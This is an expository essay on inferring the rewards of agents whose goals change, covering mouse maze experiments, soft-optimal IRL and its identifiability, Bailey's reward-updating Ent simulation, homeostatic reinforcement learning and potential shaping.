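# Inferring the rewards of agents whose goals emerge and change as they act

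## What does it mean to identify the reward behind behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each thing the agent might do, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, an observer starts with a record of what an animal, a person or a machine did and looks for the reward that would explain it. Economists, neuroscientists and roboticists all use versions of the method, and most of them assume that the reward stays the same while they watch. Many agents do not fit that assumption, because their goals form and change as they act.

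A thirsty mouse in a maze is a simple case. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's cage by a short tunnel to a dark labyrinth and filmed the animal for seven hours without intervening. The route from the entrance forks six times before it reaches one of 64 dead ends. One dead end has a port that gives a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. The ten mice that had gone without water for up to a day all found the port within 2,000 seconds, and after about ten drinks they could run to it efficiently from the entrance.

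On some trips the mouse runs to the port and then returns to its nest. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) fitted a changing reward to 200 trips. It estimated that the port was the most rewarding place at the start and that the nest overtook it after about six seconds.

Several explanations fit the mouse's behaviour. The most obvious is that it wanted water and then, having drunk, wanted to be at home. But its wants may not have changed at all, because the port is dry for 90 seconds after each drink, which would give it a reason to leave anyway. It could also want enough water in its body and a safe place to rest throughout, while only its thirst changes, which a camera can't record. Models of the experiment differ too. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) and *Probabilistic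 Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) have the mouse switching between separate intentions such as "thirsty" and "tired", whereas Ashwood and colleagues model a gradual drift.

Another reason the pattern is tidy is that Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out trips that resembled one another. Rosenberg and colleagues, who counted everything, found that the mice went on exploring after about 90% of their drinks, and that thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring.

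### A model of the mouse

To compare these readings one needs a model of the world and of the agent in it. The usual choice is a Markov decision process. It has states $s$ (for the mouse, the 127 junctions and dead ends), actions $a$ (stay, go left, go right, reverse) and transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives a number to each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The model treats the agent as maximising the expected value of

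$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a drink worth 1 that is six steps away is worth $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, now. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The port doesn't quite fit this description, because whether it holds water depends on when the mouse last drank as well as on where the mouse is.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. A strictly optimal agent would typically take one best action in every state and never any other, and real animals do not behave like that. Much of the work on IRL therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, under which the agent takes better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. In the form that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give it, with $r$ for the reward, the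 policy is

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)},$$

where

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following the soft-optimal policy afterwards, $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how readily the agent chooses actions other than the best one. The formulas for $Q$ and $V$ refer to each other, so they are called the soft value recursion. To solve them, one starts from any guess at $V$, computes $Q$, recomputes $V$ from it, and repeats until the values converge.

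Suppose that at a junction going left is worth 2, going right 1 and reversing 0. With $\lambda = 1$ the mouse goes left about 67% of the time, right 24% and back 9%. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it goes left 87% of the time, and as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero it becomes the strict optimiser again. Doubling both $\lambda$ and every reward doesn't change the behaviour, so many authors, including Ashwood and colleagues, leave $\lambda$ out and let the size of the rewards set how random the choices are.

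The randomness in this policy does not have to mean that the agent is careless. Economists have long used a model in which the agent always takes the option that is best for it at that moment, but its payoff includes a random component that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable scaling this model and the soft-optimal one produce exactly the same policy, and so the same distribution of recorded behaviour. So nobody can tell from the record alone whether the mouse chose at random or had a reason that the camera missed.

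### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the standard version, the observer must infer the reward function $r$ and knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The observer also has either the agent's whole policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell had in mind that a machine could learn a skill from an expert, or a scientist could find out what a natural system, such as the mouse, is optimising.

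They also named the main difficulty, degeneracy, which means that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a mouse might do. They proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives, and presented this as a heuristic.

Maximum-entropy IRL also assumes that the agent follows a soft-optimal policy. Every candidate reward then gives each recorded trajectory some probability, so an occasional mistake by the agent does not rule a candidate out. The observer picks the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

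Cao and colleagues split the question of what an observer could learn from unlimited data into two steps. The first is to estimate the policy from the record, which the observer can do by counting. If the mouse visits a junction often enough, the fraction of visits on which it turned left approaches its probability of turning left there. The second step, the inverse problem, is to infer the reward from the policy. More counting doesn't help here, because even a perfectly known soft-optimal policy is consistent with many reward functions. A reward function is identifiable if the data determine it, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it to a set of candidates.

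The counting step also requires that the agent's goals stay the same over time, because it pools visits from the first minute and the fifth hour as if they came from one policy.

### Three things that go by the name of reward

So far "the reward" has meant the function that the agent's behaviour maximises. People also use the word for the signal that trains an agent and, more loosely, for whatever counts as success for the agent. These three can differ, so an observer who recovers one may know little about the others.

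In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), each simulated creature has a table with a value for every action in every state. The state records the creature's energy, a resource level and whether it can currently divide. The creature takes the action with the highest value 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. After each action it receives a reward, which is the training signal and includes a bonus for a birth. The value of that action then moves a fifth of the way towards the reward.

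The creature's table is the best description of its current goal, because the update does not look ahead to later states and the creature therefore behaves as though the table were its reward function. A newborn starts with an inherited table, so it can head straight for division before it has received any reward of its own.

The success criterion, in this case whether the population thrives, is also separate from the reward signal. The birth bonus can reinforce division even when repeated division harms the population. Watching a newborn's choices could reveal a good deal about its table and something, indirectly, about the signal that trained its ancestors, but nothing about what keeps the population going.

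Data from mice hint at the same gap between training signal and current goal. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the reward inferred from the spontaneous behaviour of mice with recordings of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals in the brain. The correlation was about 0.3, so each accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other. The paper presents this as encouraging, which may be fair for an inference from behaviour alone. Noise in the recordings or a poor model of the mouse could explain much of the shortfall, so the figure does not prove that the inferred reward and the dopamine signal are different things. Still, a correlation this low makes it unsafe to treat an inferred reward as a reading of the training signal.

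A gap between reward and success need not be a fault either. For an agent with limited abilities, the reward function that leads to the most success generally differs from the success criterion, a point that *medR* (2026), a paper on designing rewards for medical decisions, takes from earlier work. The success criterion may also not be available to anyone. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) writes the reward and the measure of success as separate functions, and doubts that a unique measure of success can be found for an animal in an ecosystem.

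Here, an agent's goal means what it is pursuing at a given time, and its reward function at that time represents that goal.

### Goals from within, and environments without an end

A goal is endogenous when the agent's own state, learning or inheritance produces it and no designer sets it. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call an agent extrinsic if its goals come from outside, autotelic if it generates them entirely by itself, and teachable if others can influence how it generates them. A child is presumably teachable in this sense.

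A goal is dynamically revised when the agent, or a lineage of agents, keeps changing it as circumstances change. The reward-update rule is the process that makes these changes. A goal can be endogenous without being revised, or revised without being endogenous. An inborn taste for sugar is endogenous but may last a lifetime unchanged, while an engineer who gives a robot a new reward every month revises its goals from outside. On the obvious reading of the maze, the thirsty mouse's goals are both endogenous and dynamically revised.

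Yet the mouse's goals stay within a short list (water, home, exploration) that an experimenter could have written down beforehand. Listing the goals in advance is much less likely to be possible in an open-ended environment, which Bailey describes as one with no clear task to complete and where new phenomena can appear at any time. Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness more precisely, starting with any process that generates items over time, such as objects, challenges, goals or even reward functions. The process is open-ended for a given observer if, after any point in time, it will eventually produce an item that the observer considers new. An environment is open-ended for an observer when its challenges and objects come from such a process.

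The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct items, and no finite record can establish that it will. It also follows that two people can disagree about the same process without either being wrong. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of counting to ever higher numbers, which a naive observer would have to accept as open-ended but a more demanding one would not.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, reject novelty as the test of open-endedness because an agent can keep producing new behaviour without getting better at anything. They would call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep reaching levels of reward that require more and more information about the environment, with the amount required growing at a steady rate. A choice among a fixed, finite set of options therefore never qualifies, however long the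 agent plays.

The objection seems right for someone building a learner, but it is less useful to someone observing one, because the proposed test starts from a known reward, which the observer lacks. The observer-relative definition also matters for inference, because IRL starts with a set of candidate rewards. If the agent's goals come from a process that is open-ended for the observer, any finite set of candidates will eventually lack the right one.

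### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

An observer who only wanted to imitate the mouse would need just its policy, a table of how often it turns each way at each of the 127 places. The table would reproduce the mouse's runs without explaining what they are for, but it might no longer predict them if conditions changed. Suppose the experimenters put a bowl of water in the cage. An observer relying on the table would expect the mouse to keep running to the port, while one who knew that it runs there for water would expect the runs to become rare.

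Cao and colleagues trace this argument to the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a rule estimated under one government policy is a poor guide to behaviour under the next. An observer who knows the reward can put the new transition probabilities into the soft value recursion and solve it again to get the agent's new policy. This works only with the agent's actual reward, because another reward that fits the old behaviour equally well may give a different forecast.

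Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze by 180 degrees after four mice had learned the way to the water, so that any scent trail the mice had laid now led to the dead end opposite the water port. Three of the four went to the water on their first entry, and the fourth tried the wrong end once before finding it. An imitator that had learned to follow the scent marks would have failed this test, but one that had learned a fixed sequence of turns would have passed, because the turns that led to the port were the same as before. The result rules out the first kind of imitation but leaves open whether the mouse works out its route from what it wants.

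Knowing the reward also has limits as a basis for prediction. Bailey, whose simulated creatures pass altered rewards on to their offspring, points out that IRL cannot supply rewards for situations that nobody has observed. If a new object appears in the maze, the old record contains no direct evidence of how hard the mouse would work to reach it. Lucas's point also applies to the reward itself. If a change in conditions alters the reward as well as the behaviour, the reward inferred before the change may no longer apply. To predict such an agent, the observer needs to know how its reward changes as well as what its current reward is.

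## How can an agent's rewards arise and change from within?

Bailey starts from the problem that rewards are hard for an observer to identify when they arise within an agent and shift with its surroundings. The paper simulates how such rewards change rather than trying to infer them. In the simulation, a population of artificial creatures adjust their own reward functions from one generation to the next, and the paper tests whether these adjustments help them survive. The computer records every reward, so the simulation provides a complete history of how the rewards changed, which an observer of mice lacks.

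### A rule for updating rewards

The creatures, called Ents, live for up to 200 seconds in a three-dimensional world with plants that grow using light. They eat plants, one another, or food they make from fruit, and everything they do uses energy. An Ent that has grown large enough and stored enough energy can become ready to breed, and then produces one offspring when another Ent touches it. Every 10 seconds a batch of coins drops to the ground. Coins are useless to Ents, and collecting them takes time away from eating and breeding.

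At each step, which lasts a fiftieth of a second, an Ent receives the reward

$$R = f\,\theta_{\text{consumption}} + b\,\theta_{\text{reproduction}} + p\,\theta_{\text{pain}} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \Delta C_j\,\theta_j.$$

Here $f$ is the mass of food eaten, $b$ is the number of offspring produced and $p$ is pain, which comes from collisions, bites and early death. $\Delta C_j$ is the change in the Ent's holding of each of four "currencies", things that one Ent can give another. Coins are the fourth currency, and the other three made little difference to the results. Each coefficient $\theta$ weights its component. Bailey chose the starting values by trial and error: 1 for an offspring, 0.3 for a unit of food, 0.3 for a coin, 0.1 for each of the other currencies and −1 for dying early. The pain coefficient never changes, which gives the other six a fixed scale.

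The update rule is called RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. It works as follows.

1. An Ent inherits from its mother the six adjustable coefficients. For each one it also inherits an expectation of how much reward of that kind an Ent should have accumulated by a given age, in 20-second bands.
2. As it lives, it keeps a running total of the reward it has received from each component.
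3. When it gives birth, it compares each total with the expectation for its current age.
4. If the total is higher, it raises both the coefficient and the expectation by a fixed increment. If the total is lower, it reduces both by the same increment. The offspring inherits the results.

Suppose a mother inherited an expectation of collecting coins worth 6 but has collected coins worth only 5 when she gives birth at 90 seconds. The increment for coins is 0.0114, so she passes on a coin coefficient of 0.2886 instead of 0.3. The cut would have been the same if she had collected no coins, because the direction of the difference matters but its size does not. Lowering the coefficient to 0.04 would take about 23 cuts of this size.

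Only mothers pass on their coefficients; fathers contribute genes. Taken literally, the published pseudocode also changes the mother's own coefficients before copying them, so an Ent's rewards may change a few times during its life.

The rule does not refer to survival, so a mother who has collected more coins than expected will raise the coin reward for her offspring even if the coins harmed her. The rule can still help the population because mothers who waste their time on coins have fewer offspring, and so make fewer updates that raise the coin reward. Bailey likens this to a majority vote, with each birth counting as one vote.

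When the increments were above a certain size, the coefficients always went to their minimum or maximum, so Bailey used smaller increments. This probably happened because a lower coefficient makes the same number of coins bring in less reward, so the next mother also falls short of the expectation unless it has fallen to match.

### The coins challenge

Before testing the rule, Bailey trained the Ents until they could keep a population going and reliably collected coins. In the first experiment, Bailey froze their behaviour and varied the supply of coins, with ten runs at each of ten rates. Rates of up to 30 coins per 10 seconds did not harm the population. At 50 or more, the population died out in every run because the Ents spent too much time collecting coins.

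In the second experiment, the supply began at 10 coins per 10 seconds and rose steadily, reaching either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. The runs differed in whether behaviour (through continued learning), genes (which set traits such as body size and lifespan) and reward coefficients could change. Populations that died out were not restarted. The table gives the number of populations that survived and, where none did, the average time to collapse.

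| What could change | Coins rising faster | Coins rising more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) |
| Genes | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) |
| Behaviour | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) |
| Behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) |
| Behaviour and rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) | 9 of 12 |

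Ent populations that learned under a fixed reward lasted about 60% longer but always died out. With reward updating, most populations survived, and the average coin coefficient in the survivors fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04. The coefficients for food and reproduction hardly changed. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer left food or a mate to get one.

They could withstand more than 250 coins per 10 seconds according to the 2024 preprint of Bailey's paper, but the journal version reports only that they survived "well beyond" 50. The higher figure is plausible, since at the faster rate the supply would reach 290 by the journal version's time limit of 20,000 seconds.

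Changing the reward rescued the population faster than learning did, but the experiment does not show that no agent with a fixed reward could have survived. Even under the original coefficients, the Ents would have earned more reward by collecting fewer coins, because they would have lived longer, eaten more and avoided the penalty for early death. They died out before discovering this, and Bailey accepts that they might have discovered it with many repeated attempts.

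It is also unclear how much the comparison with expectations contributed to the results. None of the runs used randomly varying coefficients, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of having inherited, variable rewards at all.

Bailey found no systematic rise in rewards in populations of Ents with a constant coin supply, even though agents that set their own rewards might be expected to raise them all to make life easier. One possible reason is that spending more time on one rewarded activity leaves less for others that the Ents need to survive.

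#### Many rewards at once

Coin coefficients varied considerably around their averages. Early in the runs their range widened, as they rose above 0.3 in some lineages and fell in others. An Ent that collected more coins than expected tended to have offspring that did the same, so the coefficient in that lineage climbed for a while. Most of these lineages were short-lived, but new ones kept appearing even when the average was close to zero. Different Ents therefore held different reward functions at any given moment, and an observer who pooled their behaviour would mix these functions together.

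Watching a single Ent would not have helped much either. All the Ents share one policy, which the learning algorithm trains on the whole population's experience, and an Ent cannot sense its own coefficients. Two Ents with coin coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5 would therefore behave alike in the same situation. Luck and location probably explain much of the difference between lineages, since offspring appear next to their mothers. An individual's coefficients contribute to the signal that trains the population, but they are weak evidence of what that individual is currently pursuing.

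#### When bodies change too

Allowing the genes to evolve made things worse at the faster rate, where all 12 populations collapsed despite reward updating. Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of genes did more damage than helpful ones did good. As the populations shrank, there were more coins per Ent, which made the distraction worse.

At the slower rate most populations survived. The Ents evolved to be smaller and shorter-lived, their numbers grew sharply after about 14,000 seconds, and together they ended up collecting coins as fast as the coins fell. Their coin coefficient still ended at 0.03, as it had without evolution, so an observer who only counted the coins collected would have wrongly thought that the Ents had come to value coins again.

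### Vitamins, poisons and dormant rewards

Plain coins harm an Ent only by wasting its time. In a third experiment, Bailey made picking up a coin directly change the Ent's stored energy and its chance of becoming ready to breed. The stronger "vitamin" coin added 10 units of energy, ten times what a newborn starts with, and multiplied that chance by five. The weaker one added half a unit and multiplied the chance by 1.25.

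All 12 populations given vitamins survived. The coin coefficient rose to its upper limit of 1 in about 4,000 seconds with the stronger vitamin and 8,000 with the weaker. The food coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with the stronger vitamin and to 0.04 with the weaker, and the Ents ate much less.

Poisons were a harder test because the Ents began with a strong habit of collecting them. When the supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived a poison that took away half a unit of energy and halved the chance of breeding. The coefficient dropped to about 0.01 and collection almost stopped. When the supply rose faster, none of 12 survived. It isn't clear whether the faster supply alone caused the extinctions, because the fatal poison is the stronger one in the results table but the weaker one in a figure caption. The preprint also gives energy effects a tenth as large for both vitamins and for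 the weaker poison. The fall in collection is therefore better established than how it depended on the dose.

In the last experiment, Bailey trained a new population that had never encountered coins, with a coin coefficient of 0.001, and then introduced either plain coins, which were useless, or vitamins. The coefficient for plain coins stayed near zero for all 20,000 seconds. The coefficient for vitamins began to climb after one or two thousand seconds and reached its limit at around 15,000. The population had thus acquired a strong reward for something its ancestors had never encountered.

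This is the closest the simulation comes to a new goal, but the reward function had a coin component from the start, and the experiment only increased its weight. An observer who knew the seven components could have written down in advance every reward function the Ents would have, except for the exact weights. Bailey acknowledges this limitation and suggests that an agent might add a component whenever it meets something sufficiently surprising, but doesn't build such an agent.

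### Bailey's case against inferring the rewards

Bailey gives several reasons for not using IRL. It provides no information about situations that nobody has observed, has trouble with ambiguous or suboptimal behaviour, and needs a lot of computation when there are many variables. It can also infer the wrong rewards when actions depend on something the observer can't see, and several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well. The paper takes these points from earlier work and doesn't test IRL on the Ents.

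Some of the objections fit the simulation well. The populations that learned under a fixed reward and collected coins until they starved were not behaving optimally for their own coefficients. An observer who assumed they were would probably have explained the starvation by overestimating the value of a coin or underestimating the penalty for dying. Assuming a soft-optimal policy would help with occasional slips, but the whole population made this mistake persistently.

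The objection about new situations is also sound, but it applies to RULE as well as IRL. RULE has no reward for an unfamiliar object until somebody adds a component for it. RULE's advantage is that the population can then find a suitable weight by living with the object, whereas an observer has to wait and watch.

The most decisive reason is Bailey's purpose, which is to create agents that adapt to conditions that have not yet arisen. Bailey assumes no record of behaviour to learn from, and IRL needs one. This justifies the choice of method but doesn't show how well IRL would work for someone who has a record. The Ents would make a good test of IRL, since an observer's estimates could be checked against the true coefficients at every birth.

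Bailey also argues that even an observer who knew all the coefficients could mistake the goal. Suppose the food coefficient rises to 1 while the others fall away, and the Ents eat so much that they starve out a second species that had been competing with them for space. The "true goal" would then be to reduce competition for space, which the population might have achieved in some other way, but the reward function would suggest only that the goal is eating.

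The example does show that a reward function can't explain why that reward was good for the population. It is more doubtful that the example shows a hidden goal, because no Ent in it is pursuing space, and the Ents would go on eating if the second species vanished. Only the success criterion stays hidden, and an observer who recovered the reward for eating would have solved the IRL problem.

### Rewards that depend on bodily need

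In Bailey's population the coefficients drift over many generations. A thirsty animal's interest in water can disappear within minutes, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a precise account of how. They describe the animal's internal condition at time $t$ as a list of quantities $h_{i,t}$, such as its temperature or the level of glucose in its blood, each with an ideal value $h_i^*$. The animal's drive is its distance from the ideal,

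$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m},$$

where $n$ and $m$ set how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome that changes the internal state by $K_t$ is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t).$$

With $n = 4$, $m = 2$ and water as the only need, a drink that restores one unit is worth $25 - 16 = 9$ to an animal that is five units short. The same drink is worth 3 to an animal that is two units short and −1 to one that has had enough. If the animal that is two units short of water is also five units short of food, the drink is worth only about 0.3, which fits the finding that a strong need weakens an animal's interest in satisfying others.

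Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal state over time, provided it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that nearly died of thirst on the way would do as well as one that always had enough water, if both started and ended with the same drive. Discounting favours early relief, so the two animals' totals would no longer be equal.

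The reward from a drink can differ from the drink's actual benefit to the body. In an earlier experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet it took the same total amount of water to satisfy them by either route. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates from taste and smell how much good a drink will do, and that this estimate produces the reward. They explain the appeal of saccharin as an overestimate.

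The theory makes precise one reading of the mouse in the maze, in which only its thirst changes. The rule relating the animal's needs to its rewards stays the same, so an observer who could measure its internal state would see one fixed reward function. Because the rule is fixed, the animal can also learn to prepare for future needs. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature faded. When the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so the animals had been countering the need before it arose. Nothing comparable happens in Bailey's simulation, where no Ent has a reason to prepare for the coefficients its descendants will have.

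### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also change its reward by choosing a different goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys programs that invent goals and practise achieving them. It defines a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm, $z_g$ might be the coordinates where a block should end up, and $R_g$ might give more reward the closer the block gets. The agent picks a goal, rewards itself according to $R_g$, and later picks another. Its policy takes the current goal as an input, so the agent will act differently in the same state when it has a different goal.

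The reward function may therefore change every few minutes, while the process that generates and selects goals stays the same for much longer. To predict the agent beyond its present task, an observer would need to know about that process. The observer may not be able to tell from behaviour whether the goals are the agent's own. Colas and colleagues point out that engineers can often turn a program that receives its goals from outside into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside the agent. If the generator produces the same goals in both cases, the two programs will behave identically.

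The survey separates these agents from others that receive a reward for novelty, surprise or learning something, and that need not represent any goal. Such rewards also change from within, because an event that once surprised the agent may stop surprising it. An observer needs special tests to tell from behaviour which of these motives an agent has. Bailey considered basing the Ents' rewards on curiosity but decided against it, partly because a curious agent may drop a habit that keeps it alive for something newer, and partly because the designer would still have decided in advance that exploring comes first.

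### Rewards that evolution might select

All of these accounts assume a starting point, whether a set of coefficients, an ideal body temperature or a taste for novelty. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) ask which starting point evolution would favour. They define the optimal reward function for a given learning agent as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness across the environments the agent might be born into. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole life, but the agent never sees this score and learns only from its reward.

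In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it is not hungry adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns at random soon after each drink. They tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each for 75,000 steps.

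The best reward function penalised thirst, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. Every other reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents with too large a penalty kept themselves well watered but ate too little.

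A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside closed boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening a box in itself. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat the food as soon as it appeared.

Singh and colleagues found these rewards by exhaustive search rather than by simulating evolution, so the experiments show which rewards selection would favour, but not that evolution would reach them. Each reward function also stays fixed throughout the agent's life. The experiments also give a reason for the gap between reward and success, which is that a penalty for thirst helps a slow learner find the water sooner.

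Penalising thirst helps an agent learn, but may leave little trace in its behaviour afterwards. An agent rewarded only for eating would also have reason to drink, since it cannot eat while thirsty, and its learning algorithm would in theory eventually find the best route. An observer who arrived then might see two agents making the same trips between water and food, and could not tell from the trips which one was penalised for thirst.

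## How much does behaviour reveal about a reward that never changes?

Two agents with different rewards can make the same trips, even if neither reward ever changes. To isolate this problem, suppose that one agent with a fixed reward acts in one environment and plans with no deadline. The observer knows the agent's exact policy and everything in the Markov decision process except the reward. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward then comes from the inverse problem itself, not from a shortage of data.

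### An agent that never makes mistakes

If the agent is strictly optimal, the observer learns very little about its reward. Any reward that is the same for every action in every state, such as zero, fits the agent's behaviour. So does a reward of 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the rewards that fit an agent acting optimally under a fixed reward. Each state can have any number as its value. For each action the agent takes, the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next must equal the value of the current state. For every other action, this sum can be any lower number. The observer therefore knows which actions are worse than the best one but not how much worse. The description assumes that the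 agent takes every action that ties for best at least some of the time. A constant reward makes all actions tie, so under this assumption it doesn't fit an agent that avoids some action, but a huge range of other rewards still fits.

### One free number for every state

A soft-optimal agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward than a strict optimiser's, because how often it takes a worse action depends on how much worse that action is. Taking logarithms in the formula for its policy gives $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If an agent with $\lambda = 1$ takes one action four times as often as another, the first action's $Q$-value must therefore be higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A strict optimiser's choices would show only that the difference is above zero.

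But $Q$ combines the immediate reward with the value of the states that follow, and the policy does not show how much comes from each. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can divide it in any way at all. Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

produces exactly the observed policy, and $v$ is the agent's value function under that reward. The only condition is that the agent takes every action with some positive probability.

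Half of this is easy to see. Substituting the definition of $Q$ into the logarithmic formula shows that the agent's true reward has this form, with $v$ equal to its true value function $V$. The surprising part is that every other choice of $v$ works too. To prove it, Cao and colleagues take the reward built from an arbitrary $v$, let $V$ be the value function that the soft value recursion gives for this reward, and define $g(s) = (V(s) - v(s))/\lambda$. The recursion then becomes

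$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, g(s')\Big).$$

The right-hand side only averages over actions and next states, so where $g$ is smallest, the equation implies that $g_{\min} \geq \gamma g_{\min}$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $g_{\min}$ must be at least zero. Similarly, where $g$ is largest, $g_{\max} \leq \gamma g_{\max}$, so $g_{\max}$ is at most zero. Hence $g$ is zero everywhere, $V$ equals $v$, and the policy is $\pi$.

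Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves $n$ degrees of freedom in the rewards. If all four actions were available at each of the 127 places in the mouse's maze, there would be 508 rewards and 381 independent probabilities, leaving 127 degrees of freedom. More actions would give the observer more probabilities, but there would still be one degree of freedom for every state.

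### Two rooms

A small example shows how different the candidates can be. An agent lives in two rooms, one with water (W) and one with a nest (N). In each room it can stay or move to the other. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the agent takes the action leading to water with probability 0.8, so it usually stays in W and usually leaves N. The table gives the rewards for two choices of $v$.

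| Choice of $v$ | Stay in W | Leave W | Stay in N | Leave N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(W) = 0$, $v(N) = 0$ | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| $v(W) = 10$, $v(N) = 0$ | 0.78 | 8.39 | −1.61 | −9.22 |

The two rewards produce the same behaviour, although they seem to describe different agents. The first looks like that of an agent that wants water, since it penalises the actions leading away from water more heavily. The second seems to describe an agent that loves leaving the water and hates going to it. Under the second reward, leaving W earns 8.39 at once but puts the agent in N, where it must either lose 9.22 by going back or remain in a room of lower value. Counting future rewards, staying in W is worth $0.78 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.78$ and leaving is worth 8.39. The difference is again 1.39, so the agent stays 80% of the time.

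Across the four actions, the two sets of rewards have a correlation of about −0.61. This is a reason to be cautious when comparing inferred rewards with brain recordings, as in the mouse study that found a correlation of 0.3 with dopamine. Unless a method's other assumptions single out one reward, the correlation will depend partly on which of the equally good rewards the method returns.

### Potential shaping

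The two rewards differ by a change that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, called potential shaping. It takes an arbitrary function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$. In the two rooms, $\Phi(W) = -10$ and $\Phi(N) = 0$ turn the first reward into the second. Leaving W, for example, gains $0 + 10$, which takes it from −1.61 to 8.39.

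Shaping doesn't affect behaviour because, from a given starting state, it changes the agent's total discounted reward by the same amount whatever the agent does. The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on its first step and loses the same amount, after discounting, on its second. Over an endless path, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started.

Ng and his colleagues showed that shaping a reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment. In a given environment, many other changes to the reward also preserve the optimal policy of a strict optimiser. If the agent is instead soft-optimal and its reward depends on the state and action, the result of Cao and colleagues means that shaping is the only change that preserves its policy.

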